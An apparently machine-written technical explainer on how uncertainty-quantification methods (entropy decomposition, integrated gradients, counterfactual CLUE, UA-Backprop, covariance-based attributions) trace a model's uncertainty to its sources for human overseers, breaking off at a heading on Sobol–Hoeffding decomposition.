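# Explaining the sources of model uncertainty to human overseers

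## What does it mean to say where a model's uncertainty comes from?

Many machine-learning models return a prediction for each case and a number that indicates how much confidence the prediction deserves. A screening model in an eye clinic may output "refer this patient" with a probability of 0.9, and a valuation model may output a house price with a margin of error. In most important uses, a person, called the overseer, then has to decide whether to accept the output, check it (with a second test or a colleague's opinion, for example) or override it.

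Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates a model's uncertainty as a number. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) argues that this is useful in practice because people may not question a model that is 95% confident in a wrong answer, while a high uncertainty score gives someone the chance to step in.

An uncertainty score alone gives the overseer little idea of what to do next. A blurred photograph and a patient unlike anyone in the training data might both produce a probability of 0.6. It makes sense to retake the blurred photograph, but a new photograph of the unusual patient would not help. Researchers have therefore begun building methods to explain the uncertainty, which *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) calls explainable uncertainty quantification. These methods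 are meant to show where the uncertainty comes from, a phrase that has several meanings.

### How a model produces an uncertainty score

A classifier is a model that chooses among a fixed set of labels. Its last layer outputs one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so label i, with logit zᵢ, gets probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). With two labels and logits of 2.2 and 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.9 and 0.1. The highest probability often serves as the confidence score.

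Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is about one output, expressed as a number. For classifiers, the usual measure is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one label has probability 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.325 nats, and (0.5, 0.5) has ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, the maximum for two labels.

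A single network gives only one set of probabilities for an input. If the same design is trained again on the same data from different random starting weights, the new network will output something quite different on some inputs, and the original network's softmax probabilities do not indicate this. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, which more training data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, which more data or a better model could reduce. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) notes that an ordinary softmax classifier can estimate only the aleatoric part.

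*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an online demonstration for retinal screening that includes an example of this. In one photograph, the macula, the central part of the retina, is not clearly visible, yet a single model outputs an overconfident probability that the patient needs referral for macular degeneration. Models that started from different random weights disagree substantially about the same photograph. This is a single photograph chosen for display, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

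A deep ensemble is the direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Engineers train several networks independently from different random starting points, run the input through all of them and average the probabilities. They commonly use five networks, which takes five times as much computation as using one. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Dropout, originally designed to reduce overfitting, switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units during training. If engineers leave it on afterwards and run the same input through the network repeatedly, each pass gives a somewhat different output, and the passes can stand in for separate networks. Both methods produce an ensemble in the broad sense, meaning several versions of a model whose disagreement on an input is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

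Dropout takes less compute than training several networks independently, but it gives weaker estimates of uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the dropout passes all stay close to a single solution, whereas independently trained networks reach quite different ones. Dropout therefore tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly on inputs far from the training data.

### Splitting the entropy in two

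Once there is an ensemble, a standard identity divides its predictive uncertainty:

total entropy = mutual information + expected entropy

Total entropy is the entropy of the ensemble members' averaged probabilities. Expected entropy is the average of the members' own entropies, and it serves as the aleatoric part. Mutual information serves as the epistemic part, and in practice one computes it by subtracting expected entropy from total entropy. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) defines it as the drop in predictive entropy that would come from knowing the model's parameters. It is high when learning which member to believe would remove much of the uncertainty.

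If the two members of an ensemble predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each member's entropy is 0.325, so the average member entropy is also 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction and total entropy are the same, but each member's entropy is 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero.

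| Members' predictions | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

An overseer who sees only the total uncertainty cannot tell the contradicting pair from the undecided pair. The contradicting members are fairly sure of opposite answers, and more training data might show which is right. More data of the same sort would not help the undecided pair, whose members agree that both answers are equally likely. An overseer with only one network has even less information, because a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.325 nats whether a second network would have agreed with it or contradicted it.

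The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty has proved useful in active learning, where a team with a large pool of unlabelled examples pays to label the ones that should improve the model most. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments in which picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty beat both random picking and picking by entropy. Picking examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Total entropy is a poor guide because it includes aleatoric uncertainty, so part of the labelling budget goes to cases that more labels cannot resolve.

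When the output is a number, such as a price, variance replaces entropy. Each member outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part.

### Three meanings of "source"

A classic work in decision science separates what a decision maker is uncertain about from what causes the uncertainty. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to machine learning and treats the cause as what needs explaining. But "cause" is imprecise, and papers on the subject use "source" to refer to the kind of uncertainty (aleatoric or epistemic), the feature responsible for it, or the stage at which it entered.

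The entropy identity splits uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic kinds, but this split is less of a fact about the world than it seems. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a "modeling convention" because the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model and the features available. Gruber and colleagues illustrate this with a fair die. The uncertainty about a throw is all aleatoric if nobody measures anything about it, but if somebody could measure the die's starting position and every movement, the outcome would be predictable and the aleatoric part would vanish.

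Ordinary data behave in the same way. Suppose that half the houses of a certain size have new interiors and sell for about $1.1 million, while the other half sell for about $0.9 million, with a standard deviation of $50,000 inside each group. A model with no column for the interior faces a variance of 50² + 100² = 12,500 (in thousands of dollars, squared), which is a standard deviation of about $112,000. To that model all of it is noise. Yet four-fifths of the variance comes from a column that nobody filled in. (The split can also go wrong for reasons that lie in the estimate itself, which is a separate problem.)

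A feature is one part of the input, such as a pixel, a table column or a word. Calling a feature the source of uncertainty means that its value in this case makes the model unsure. An uncertainty attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature contributes to the predictive uncertainty. According to Schiller and colleagues, most work on explaining uncertainty has taken this form, and gradient methods are one way to compute the scores. An attribution can only divide the uncertainty among features that the model receives. In the example of the interiors, it would have to assign the variance due to the missing column to floor area, location or other features in the table.

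The stage is the point in building or using a model where the uncertainty entered. Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, list five causes: variability in the real world, measurement errors (including wrong labels), the structure of the network, chance effects in training, and inputs that do not belong to the task, such as a bird shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Gruber and colleagues argue that the field has largely ignored how its data were generated, and they add unrecorded variables, missing entries and changes in the world after training. Some estimators target a single stage. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) estimates how much a prediction varies because of noise in the training responses, and how much it varies when the choice of training examples is also treated as random.

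Language models add further sources of uncertainty, because the problem may be in the request or the material supplied with it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses queries that leave out something the model needs and answers that the supplied context does not support. Uncertainty can also come from conflicting evidence, when documents in the context contradict one another.

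The stage where uncertainty enters does not determine whether it is aleatoric or epistemic, and measurement can produce both. The engineering tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) explains that random sensor noise produces aleatoric uncertainty, while a consistent sensor bias adds epistemic uncertainty, which better data would reduce. In the retinal photograph, the fault lies in the image, at the measurement stage, but it showed up as disagreement between models, which counts as epistemic.

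The mismatch is easy to calculate for labelling errors. Imagine that 10% of patients with a given set of test results have a disease, and that annotators get one label in ten wrong at random. The share of positive labels is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With enough data, every member of an ensemble will converge on 0.18, so the epistemic part is zero. The entropy has risen from 0.325 to 0.471 nats, and the identity assigns all of it to the aleatoric part, which is supposed to be irreducible, even though a second round of careful labelling would reduce it. Gruber and colleagues derive the general formula for this bias, class it as model uncertainty, and point out that a larger sample does not remove it.

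### Explaining a prediction and explaining its uncertainty

Most research on explainable AI tries to identify which features led a model to its prediction, such as a label or a price. The features that explain the model's uncertainty can be entirely different. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, which each take values between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so a standard explanation attributes the prediction entirely to X. But Z alone determines how far the outcome is likely to stray from that prediction. The standard explanation is the same whether Z is 0.05, when the outcome falls within 0.1 of the prediction about 95% of the time, or 0.9, when the prediction is close to useless.

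*Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that labelled a photograph of a white wolf as a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. The explanation of the label picks out a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty picks out a wolf's head, fur and legs. Someone who read only the explanation of the label would see good reasons to accept the wrong answer.

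A single feature can also affect both a model's prediction and its uncertainty. *GS-BART* (2025) analyzed house sales in King County and found that living area was the most important continuous variable apart from location. The estimated price rises with area, jumps above 5,000 square feet and then levels off. Larger houses are also harder to price. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reports that prices become more variable as lot size and floor area increase in a standard dataset of 88 houses sold around Boston in 1990.

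Suppose an ensemble of two models estimates the price of a 6,500-square-foot house. One member estimates $2.0 million and the other $2.6 million, each with a standard deviation of $300,000. The ensemble's estimate is $2.3 million, and the size of the house is the main reason it is so high. Size is also the main reason to doubt the estimate. Large houses sell at widely scattered prices, which accounts for the members' own standard deviations. They are also rare in the training data, so the members have few examples to constrain their estimates and disagree more. Here the two effects each contribute a variance of 0.09 (in millions of dollars, squared), which gives a combined standard deviation of about $424,000.

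Attributing the uncertainty to floor area would be correct, but the overseer still would not know which of the two effects was causing it. If the training data contain too few large houses, sales records from a neighbouring county would help. More records of the same kind would not help if buyers of large houses pay for features missing from the data, and someone would have to inspect the house.

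## How do gradient methods trace uncertainty back to the input?

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, so a computer can work out how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. That rate of change is a partial derivative, and the partial derivatives for all the input features form the gradient. Backpropagation computes gradients by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. Engineers normally use it in training to find out how to adjust the weights. But an entropy or a variance is just one more calculation on the network's outputs, so backpropagation can also compute how much an uncertainty score would change with each input pixel or table column.

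### The plain gradient

The simplest gradient method gives feature i the score |∂U/∂xᵢ|, where U is the uncertainty score and xᵢ is the feature's value. *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) applies this to networks with a probability distribution over their weights, so that drawing several sets of weights gives an ensemble. The method splits the predictive variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts, takes the gradient of each part's square root, and averages the gradients' absolute values over a test set. The first experiment used artificial data in which y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3|cos(x₂/2)|ε, where ε is random noise, so x₁ sets the shape of the curve and x₂ sets the amount of noise. As one would hope, the epistemic part was sensitive to x₁ and the aleatoric part to x₂.

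Uncertainty can be sensitive to an input that does not contribute to it. In one real dataset, from a ship's gas turbine, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor never vary. The epistemic uncertainty was very sensitive to both, because the training data did not show what would happen if either one changed. An engineer who plans to run the turbine in other conditions should know this, but at their usual values the temperature and pressure do not cause the model's uncertainty.

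The difference matters most where the uncertainty is greatest. Suppose a classifier has two labels and two features, and the first label's logit exceeds the second's by z = x₁ − x₂. If p is the probability of the first label, the slope of the entropy with respect to z is −z × p(1 − p). At z = 2.2, p is about 0.9 and the slope is about −0.20. For the input (1, 1), z is 0, p is 0.5 and the entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, so the slope is zero. The plain gradient therefore gives both features a score of zero, even though the model is unsure because the two features push z in opposite directions.

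Gradients can also be very small simply because the uncertainty estimates are small, as Wang and colleagues point out in the paper that introduced UA-Backprop, a method described below. The derivative can also differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, which leaves a noisy map of scattered dots. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this noise to the irregular way a network's gradient varies from one input to the next. It cites earlier work in which changes too small to see drastically altered gradient-based explanations while the predictions stayed the same. One remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Wang and colleagues used 50 copies, which requires 50 backward passes for each image.

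### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017 for explaining predictions, deals with flat spots by looking at more than one point. The user picks a reference input x⁰, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, computing the gradient at many points on the way. The score for feature i is

(xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ) × the average of ∂U/∂xᵢ along the line.

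By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these scores add up to U(x) − U(x⁰), the difference in uncertainty between the input and the baseline. If the baseline has no uncertainty, the scores add up to U(x), the quantity being explained. This property is called completeness. Features that make the model more certain can have negative scores.

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to entropy by replacing U with H. In one picture from a dataset of cats and dogs, the positive scores fall on a leash and a human hand. These could plausibly explain the classifier's uncertainty, although one can find a plausible explanation for many heatmaps.

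The scores depend on the baseline. In the classifier above, with z = x₁ − x₂ and the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) seems the natural choice, but it gives both features a score of zero again. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), z is always 0, the entropy never changes and the gradient is zero throughout. The scores still satisfy the theorem, since they add up to the difference in entropy between the input and the baseline, which is zero.

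A baseline of (6, 0) works better, because z is 6 there and the entropy is only 0.017 nats. Along the line from there to (1, 1), z falls by 6 and the entropy rises by 0.676. The first feature's fall from 6 to 1 accounts for five-sixths of the change in z, so it gets a score of 0.563, and the second feature gets 0.113. With a baseline of (0, 6), where the model is just as sure of the other label, the two scores swap. Both sets of scores add up to the full rise in entropy, but the main source of the same uncertainty is the first feature under one baseline and the second feature under the other.

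With images, the usual baseline is a plain black or white picture. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ, so with a black baseline, black pixels always get a score of zero, even if a dark patch causes the model's uncertainty. The model's prediction for a black picture may also have high entropy, in which case the scores add up to less than the uncertainty of interest. Perez and colleagues raise another problem with the half-faded pictures along the line, which look unlike anything in the training data. The gradients at those points add noise and artefacts to the result.

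### Counterfactual CLUE

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, had meanwhile dropped attribution by gradient sizes altogether. Their method looks for a small, realistic change to the input that would make the model more certain, and the features that change are the explanation. It is known as CLUE, for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. (An unrelated method for language models has the same name, so "counterfactual CLUE" is safer.)

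Adjusting the input directly along the gradient to find such a change can lower the uncertainty but produce a meaningless input. When the researchers tried this on a handwritten digit, the resulting image had low entropy but looked like noise. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they add that too long a step along the gradient can raise the uncertainty. Networks give confident answers to many meaningless inputs, and an unconstrained search tends to end at one of them. The researchers compare this to telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's age had been −10.

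This is why the method needs a generative model, meaning a second network that has learned what realistic inputs look like. Antorán and colleagues use a variational autoencoder. One half of it, the encoder, compresses an input into a short list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, turns any such list into a realistic input. Counterfactual CLUE searches among the lists. It looks for the list z that minimises

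uncertainty of decode(z) + distance between decode(z) and the original input.

The search starts from the encoding of the original input and takes up to 35 gradient steps, each backpropagating through both the classifier and the decoder. Subtracting the original input from the result shows what changed. For tables, the researchers highlight a continuous feature only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points.

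The search has to be run again for every input, because its objective includes the original input and no formula gives the minimum directly. Wang and colleagues timed the method at about 18 seconds for one small colour picture, against half a second for UA-Backprop. If the autoencoder's decoder is too simple, it smooths away whatever was unusual about the input, so the uncertainty drops before the search begins and the "explanation" only shows where the reconstruction went wrong. There may also be several explanations for the same input. For one person in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, changing the prior offences and the degree of the charge made the model more certain, but so did changing the person's sex and age range instead. An overseer who saw only one of these explanations would get an incomplete picture.

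Perez and colleagues combined the two approaches. They use a counterfactual search to find a realistic baseline that gets the same label as the original input with almost no uncertainty. They then connect the baseline to the input through the autoencoder. The steps in between are decoded pictures of plausible digits or faces, and a short straight segment at the end corrects for reconstruction errors. Integrating the gradient of the entropy along this path gives scores that add up to nearly the whole entropy. In the two-feature example, requiring the same label would determine whether (6, 0) or (0, 6) is the baseline, unless they were exactly tied. The method requires a generative model, and two optimisations for each input.

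### UA-Backprop

Hanjing Wang and colleagues designed UA-Backprop in 2023 to work without either of those. They wanted an attribution that is complete, has no negative scores and avoids vanishing gradients. The method works backwards through an ensemble of classifiers, dividing the uncertainty first among the class probabilities, then among the logits and finally among the pixels.

Entropy is a sum with one term per class, so it can be split exactly among the classes. Class i's share of the total uncertainty is −p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ, where p̄ᵢ is the ensemble members' average probability for the class. Its share of the aleatoric uncertainty is the average of −pᵢ log pᵢ over the members, where pᵢ is each member's own probability for the class. Its share of the epistemic uncertainty is its total share minus its aleatoric share.

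The contradicting pair from earlier has predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty. For the first class, the average probability is 0.5, so its share of the total uncertainty is −0.5 ln 0.5 = 0.347 nats. The members' terms are −0.9 ln 0.9 = 0.095 and −0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.230, which average 0.163. The epistemic share is the difference, 0.184 nats. The second class has the same probabilities in the opposite order, so its epistemic share is also 0.184 nats.

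**From probabilities to logits.** Each probability depends on every logit, so UA-Backprop divides each class's share of the uncertainty among the logits using the derivatives of the softmax. The derivative of pⱼ is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) with respect to its own logit and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to the logit of another class i. These derivatives can be tiny or negative. To turn them into proportions, the method divides them by pⱼ and by a temperature constant τ₁, then applies another softmax so the results are positive and add up to 1.

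For the member that predicts (0.9, 0.1), with τ₁ = 0.55, 0.590 of the first probability's share goes to its own logit and 0.410 to the other. For the second probability, the fractions are 0.963 and 0.037. The first logit therefore receives 0.184 × (0.590 + 0.037) = 0.115 nats and the second receives 0.253 nats. For the second member, these two values are swapped.

Wang and colleagues set τ₁ to 0.55 for colour pictures and 0.08 for handwritten digits. Setting τ₁ to 0.08 here would assign 0.170 and 0.198 nats to the same member's logits. Only this setting in the explanation method changes; the ensemble and the total of 0.368 nats stay the same.

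For each logit in each member, the method makes a map of the pixels that affect it. Several existing techniques can make this map, and the researchers chose FullGrad. FullGrad relies on a property of networks built from rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is the sum of each input times its gradient and each bias (a constant the network adds along the way) times its gradient. For example, a one-unit network that computes max(0, 2x − 1) outputs 5 at x = 3, where the input contributes 2 × 3 = 6 and the bias contributes −1.

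This exact sum holds for logits but not for an entropy, because softmax and the logarithm break the property it relies on. UA-Backprop avoids this problem by applying FullGrad only to the logits, but it then takes absolute values, so the sum is no longer exact. It averages the result over the colour channels and applies another softmax, with a temperature τ₂, so that the values in each map are positive and add up to 1. It then multiplies each logit's map by that logit's share of the uncertainty, adds up the maps and averages over the members.

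The result is complete, meaning that the pixel scores add up to U, because each stage preserves the total. The first stage divides the entropy exactly, and the proportions in the middle stage add up to 1. Each map also adds up to 1, so spreading a logit's share over the pixels leaves the amount unchanged.

Any maps that add up to 1 would give pixel scores that add up to the total uncertainty. Suppose a picture has two pixels and both members of the ensemble have the same maps, (0.8, 0.2) for the first logit and (0.3, 0.7) for the second. Averaged over the two members, each logit contributes 0.184 nats. The first pixel gets 0.184 × 1.1 = 0.202 and the second gets 0.184 × 0.9 = 0.166, for a total of 0.368. The total would still be 0.368 if both maps were replaced with (0.5, 0.5) or with maps from another photograph. So completeness is no evidence of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation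 matches what the uncertainty estimate depends on.

Softmax normalisation never outputs zero, so even a pixel that has no influence on the network gets a positive score. Because every score is positive, the method cannot show that part of a picture makes the model more certain.

A more serious difficulty is that the pixel maps show which pixels strongly affect a logit, whether or not the ensemble members disagree about those pixels. Suppose that pixel A adds 3 to a logit in both members of an ensemble, while pixel B adds 1 in one member and subtracts 1 in the other. All the disagreement about the logit comes from B. In absolute value, though, A's effect is 3 and B's is 1 in both members, so both maps give A the larger score. UA-Backprop uses the disagreement to decide how much uncertainty each logit carries, but it then traces the logits back to the pixels separately for each member. Experiments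 are needed to show how much harm this does in practice. Wang and colleagues report favourable results, in which blurring the highest-scoring pixels lowered the uncertainty.

### Training an output for the variance

The other way to simplify the problem is to make the uncertainty an ordinary output of the network. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, published in 2025, do this for models that predict a number. They give the last layer a second output, so that the network returns both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input. They then train it to minimise

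log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²,

summed over the training examples, where y is the true value. Nobody has to tell the network how noisy each example is, because the two terms pull against each other. If the predictions for a certain kind of input typically miss by 3, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 0 + 9 = 9. A variance of 81 gives 4.4 + 0.1 = 4.5. The minimum is at a variance of 9, the squared error itself, where the loss is 2.2 + 1 = 3.2.

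Training large networks on this loss from the start can be unstable, so Iversen and colleagues first train the mean using the ordinary squared error, then switch to the combined loss. This also lets engineers add a variance output to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

Once the model has a variance output, any method for explaining a prediction will also explain the variance. The researchers tried integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP. LRP starts with the output and distributes it backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds over all possible orders of adding them. In the example where the outcome has mean X and standard deviation Z, a well-trained variance output would approximate Z². Integrated gradients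 from a baseline of zero would then correctly assign all of the variance to Z.

The explanation is attractive because it needs no ensemble, generative model or new theory. Iversen and colleagues suggest that it could show, for example, that a model is less certain about people of a particular age even when the training data represent every age group equally.

The variance output is trained on the model's errors on the training data, so it estimates how much outcomes vary among similar cases. It has no training signal in regions without data. For a patient unlike anyone in the training set, it might return a small variance, and an attribution would then explain that variance faithfully but leave out the main reason for doubt. Detecting such cases usually takes an ensemble.

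### Covariances between explanations

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to explain disagreement among the members of an ensemble. The method explains each member's prediction separately and looks at how the explanations vary, rather than taking the gradient of an uncertainty score. It divides the variance of the members' outputs, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, among the input features.

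Suppose that an attribution method divides member m's output yₘ among the features, so that yₘ = rₘ₁ + rₘ₂ + … + rₘd. The average output is then the sum of the average attributions, and the member's deviation from it is the sum of the deviations of its attributions:

yₘ − ȳ = Σᵢ (rₘᵢ − r̄ᵢ).

The variance is the average of the square of this over the members. Squaring a sum gives every product of two terms, so

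s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ average over m of (rₘᵢ − r̄ᵢ)(rₘⱼ − r̄ⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ).

The ensemble variance is the sum of all the covariances between feature attributions. These covariances form a square table with a row and a column for each feature. The diagonal contains the variance of each feature's attribution, and the other entries are the covariances between the attributions of two different features.

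Completeness follows from the algebra here, without a normalising step, provided the attributions add up to the output. With integrated gradients, they add up to the change in output from the baseline instead. If the members already disagree at the baseline, the table divides the variance of that change, which can differ from s².

The method handles pixels A and B correctly. A's attribution is 3 in both members, so its variance is zero and so is its covariance with anything else. B's attribution is 1 in one member and −1 in the other, so its variance is 1, which accounts for all of the disagreement.

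When each member is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the entry for features i and j is Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) × xᵢxⱼ. A feature contributes on its own if its value is nonzero and its weight varies between members. Researchers often rescale their data so that zero is the training average, which means an exactly average value can never count as a source of uncertainty. In an application to electricity prices, Bley and colleagues avoided this by replacing each value x with four numbers, 1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x, which cannot all be zero.

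The off-diagonal entries can cancel the diagonal ones. For the input x = (1, 1), two linear members with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both output 0, so the output variance is 0. But their attributions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each feature's attribution has mean 0 and variance 1, so both diagonal entries are 1. Both off-diagonal entries are −1, so the four entries sum to 0. A display that showed only the diagonal would mark both features as sources of uncertainty even though the members agree.

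The same diagonal can go with quite different amounts of uncertainty:

| Members' weights, for x = (1, 1) | Outputs | Variance | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2, 0, 0, −2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2, −2 | 4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The cancelling case can arise with realistic data. Floor area and number of rooms carry much of the same information about a house. One member of an ensemble may put most of the weight on area and another on rooms, yet both will predict about the same price for an ordinary house. The diagonal would flag both features, even though the members disagree only about how to weight them. Their predictions would differ for a house with a large area and few rooms.

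Showing only the diagonal also hides which features reduce the uncertainty. With weights (3, −1) and (−3, 1) and the same input, the outputs are 2 and −2 and the variance is 4. The diagonal entries are 9 and 1, but the second feature partly offsets the first in both members, and without it the variance would be 9. Bley and colleagues offer a second summary that keeps this information by scoring each feature with the sum of its row. The row sums here are 9 − 3 = 6 and −3 + 1 = −2, which add up to 4 and correctly give the second feature a negative score. For linear members, integrated gradients of the variance from a baseline of zero give exactly these row sums. Row sums also have a drawback, since two features with strong effects that cancel both score zero.

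The diagonal is still the more common choice. A full table for a picture of 1,000 pixels has a million entries, too many for a person to read. Bley and colleagues also found that the diagonal did better than the row sums in their tests of faithfulness. They suggest that the pairwise entries are valid only close to the original input and become unreliable once the test changes features. Schiller and colleagues define the uncertainty attribution as the diagonal. They add that the covariance method requires attributions that add up to the prediction and respond to it linearly, which rules out versions of SHAP that rely on random sampling. With those versions, random variation between runs would look like disagreement between ensemble members.

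Bley and colleagues trained ten networks to forecast the next day's electricity prices in Germany and looked at three days in February 2020, when a storm produced a lot of wind power. Some of the strongest off-diagonal entries, which score pairs of inputs, linked high renewable production with low demand around midnight. This led them to residual demand, the demand left after renewable supply is subtracted. Over the whole month, the ensemble was less certain when residual demand was low. Separate scores for production and demand would have made this relationship harder to see.

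### Newer gradient methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to show the kind of uncertainty as well as its location. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) converts fake-image detectors into Bayesian networks and produces two maps for each image. One is a conventional map of the regions that influenced the decision, averaged over random samples of the weights. The other traces the uncertainty back to the pixels, so researchers can compare it with the flaws image generators leave behind.

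*Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) draws separate maps for missing evidence and conflicting evidence. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of K classes instead of probabilities. With S = Σ(eₖ + 1), the belief in class k is eₖ/S, and the remainder, K/S, is the vacuity, or lack of evidence. With two classes and no evidence, the vacuity is 1. Evidence of (18, 0) gives beliefs of 0.9 and 0 with a vacuity of 0.1. Evidence of (9, 9) gives beliefs of 0.45 each with the same vacuity, but the evidence now conflicts, which a second quantity, dissonance, measures. The network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one without an ensemble.

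To turn the two measures into maps, Jeong and colleagues first make a FullGrad map for each class and scale it to run from 0 to 1. The vacuity at a pixel is 1 minus the sum of the class maps, each weighted by the belief in its class. A pixel that matters to no class therefore gets the maximum score of 1. With evidence of (18, 0), the most important pixel of the object would score 0.1 and the blank background would score 1, even though the network has plenty of evidence. The map shows where the network found no evidence, including areas like this background that are irrelevant to the classification.

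The dissonance map considers pairs of classes whose beliefs both exceed 0.1. At each pixel, it multiplies the smaller of the two class maps' values by the average belief, so a pixel scores highly only if both classes depend on it. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a cat, the network's belief is 0.35 for cat and 0.37 for dog. The map shows the conflict around the face and upper body, where the two animals look alike.

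It works less well for a photograph of a parachutist near the Statue of Liberty. The network has no class for statues, and its belief is 0.47 for parachute and 0.33 for church. The evidence for the two labels lies in different parts of the picture, so the smaller value is low almost everywhere, even though the overall dissonance is high, at 0.65. Rescaling the map for display can hide how low the scores are. An overseer would understand this case better from the two class maps side by side, which show that the picture contains two objects.

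In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang and colleagues use gradients in a supporting role. Their uncertainty score comes from trying to reconstruct the patient's data. A feature that the model reconstructs badly is probably unusual. The score combines the errors for all the features, so each feature's error serves as its attribution. One version uses gradient-based attributions of the prediction to discount the errors, so a strange value in a feature that hardly affects the diagnosis adds little to the uncertainty. The method computes the feature scores first and builds the uncertainty estimate from them, which reverses the usual order.

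Noise in the gradients remains a research problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, reweights the points on the path from the baseline to suppress this noise while keeping real effects. It computes the weights by applying a softmax to the squared gradients, with a temperature that controls how strongly the method reacts to irregularities. The method explains predictions rather than uncertainty, but the gradient of an entropy passes through the same layers of the network and picks up the same irregularities.

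## How do engineers divide an output's variance among its causes?

Engineers who run computer simulations had to trace uncertainty to its sources long before anyone tried it with neural networks. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that predicts the stress in the wall of a patient's aorta. One of its inputs is the stiffness of the tissue, which nobody can measure exactly, so the predicted stress is uncertain too. A simulation usually has many such inputs, and better measurements cost money, so the engineer has to decide which ones to pay for.

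Engineers divide an output's variance among its causes using a family of methods called global sensitivity analysis. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw many sets of inputs, run the simulation on each set and calculate how much each input contributes to the spread of the outputs. The inputs vary over their whole ranges, whereas a gradient only describes small changes around one point. The position paper *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists several purposes for these methods, including finding where new data would reduce uncertainty most and which inputs matter so little that engineers can fix them at any convenient value.

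Engineers most commonly use variance decomposition, which splits the output's variance into shares due to each uncertain input and to interactions between inputs.

### The Sobol–Hoeffding decomposition

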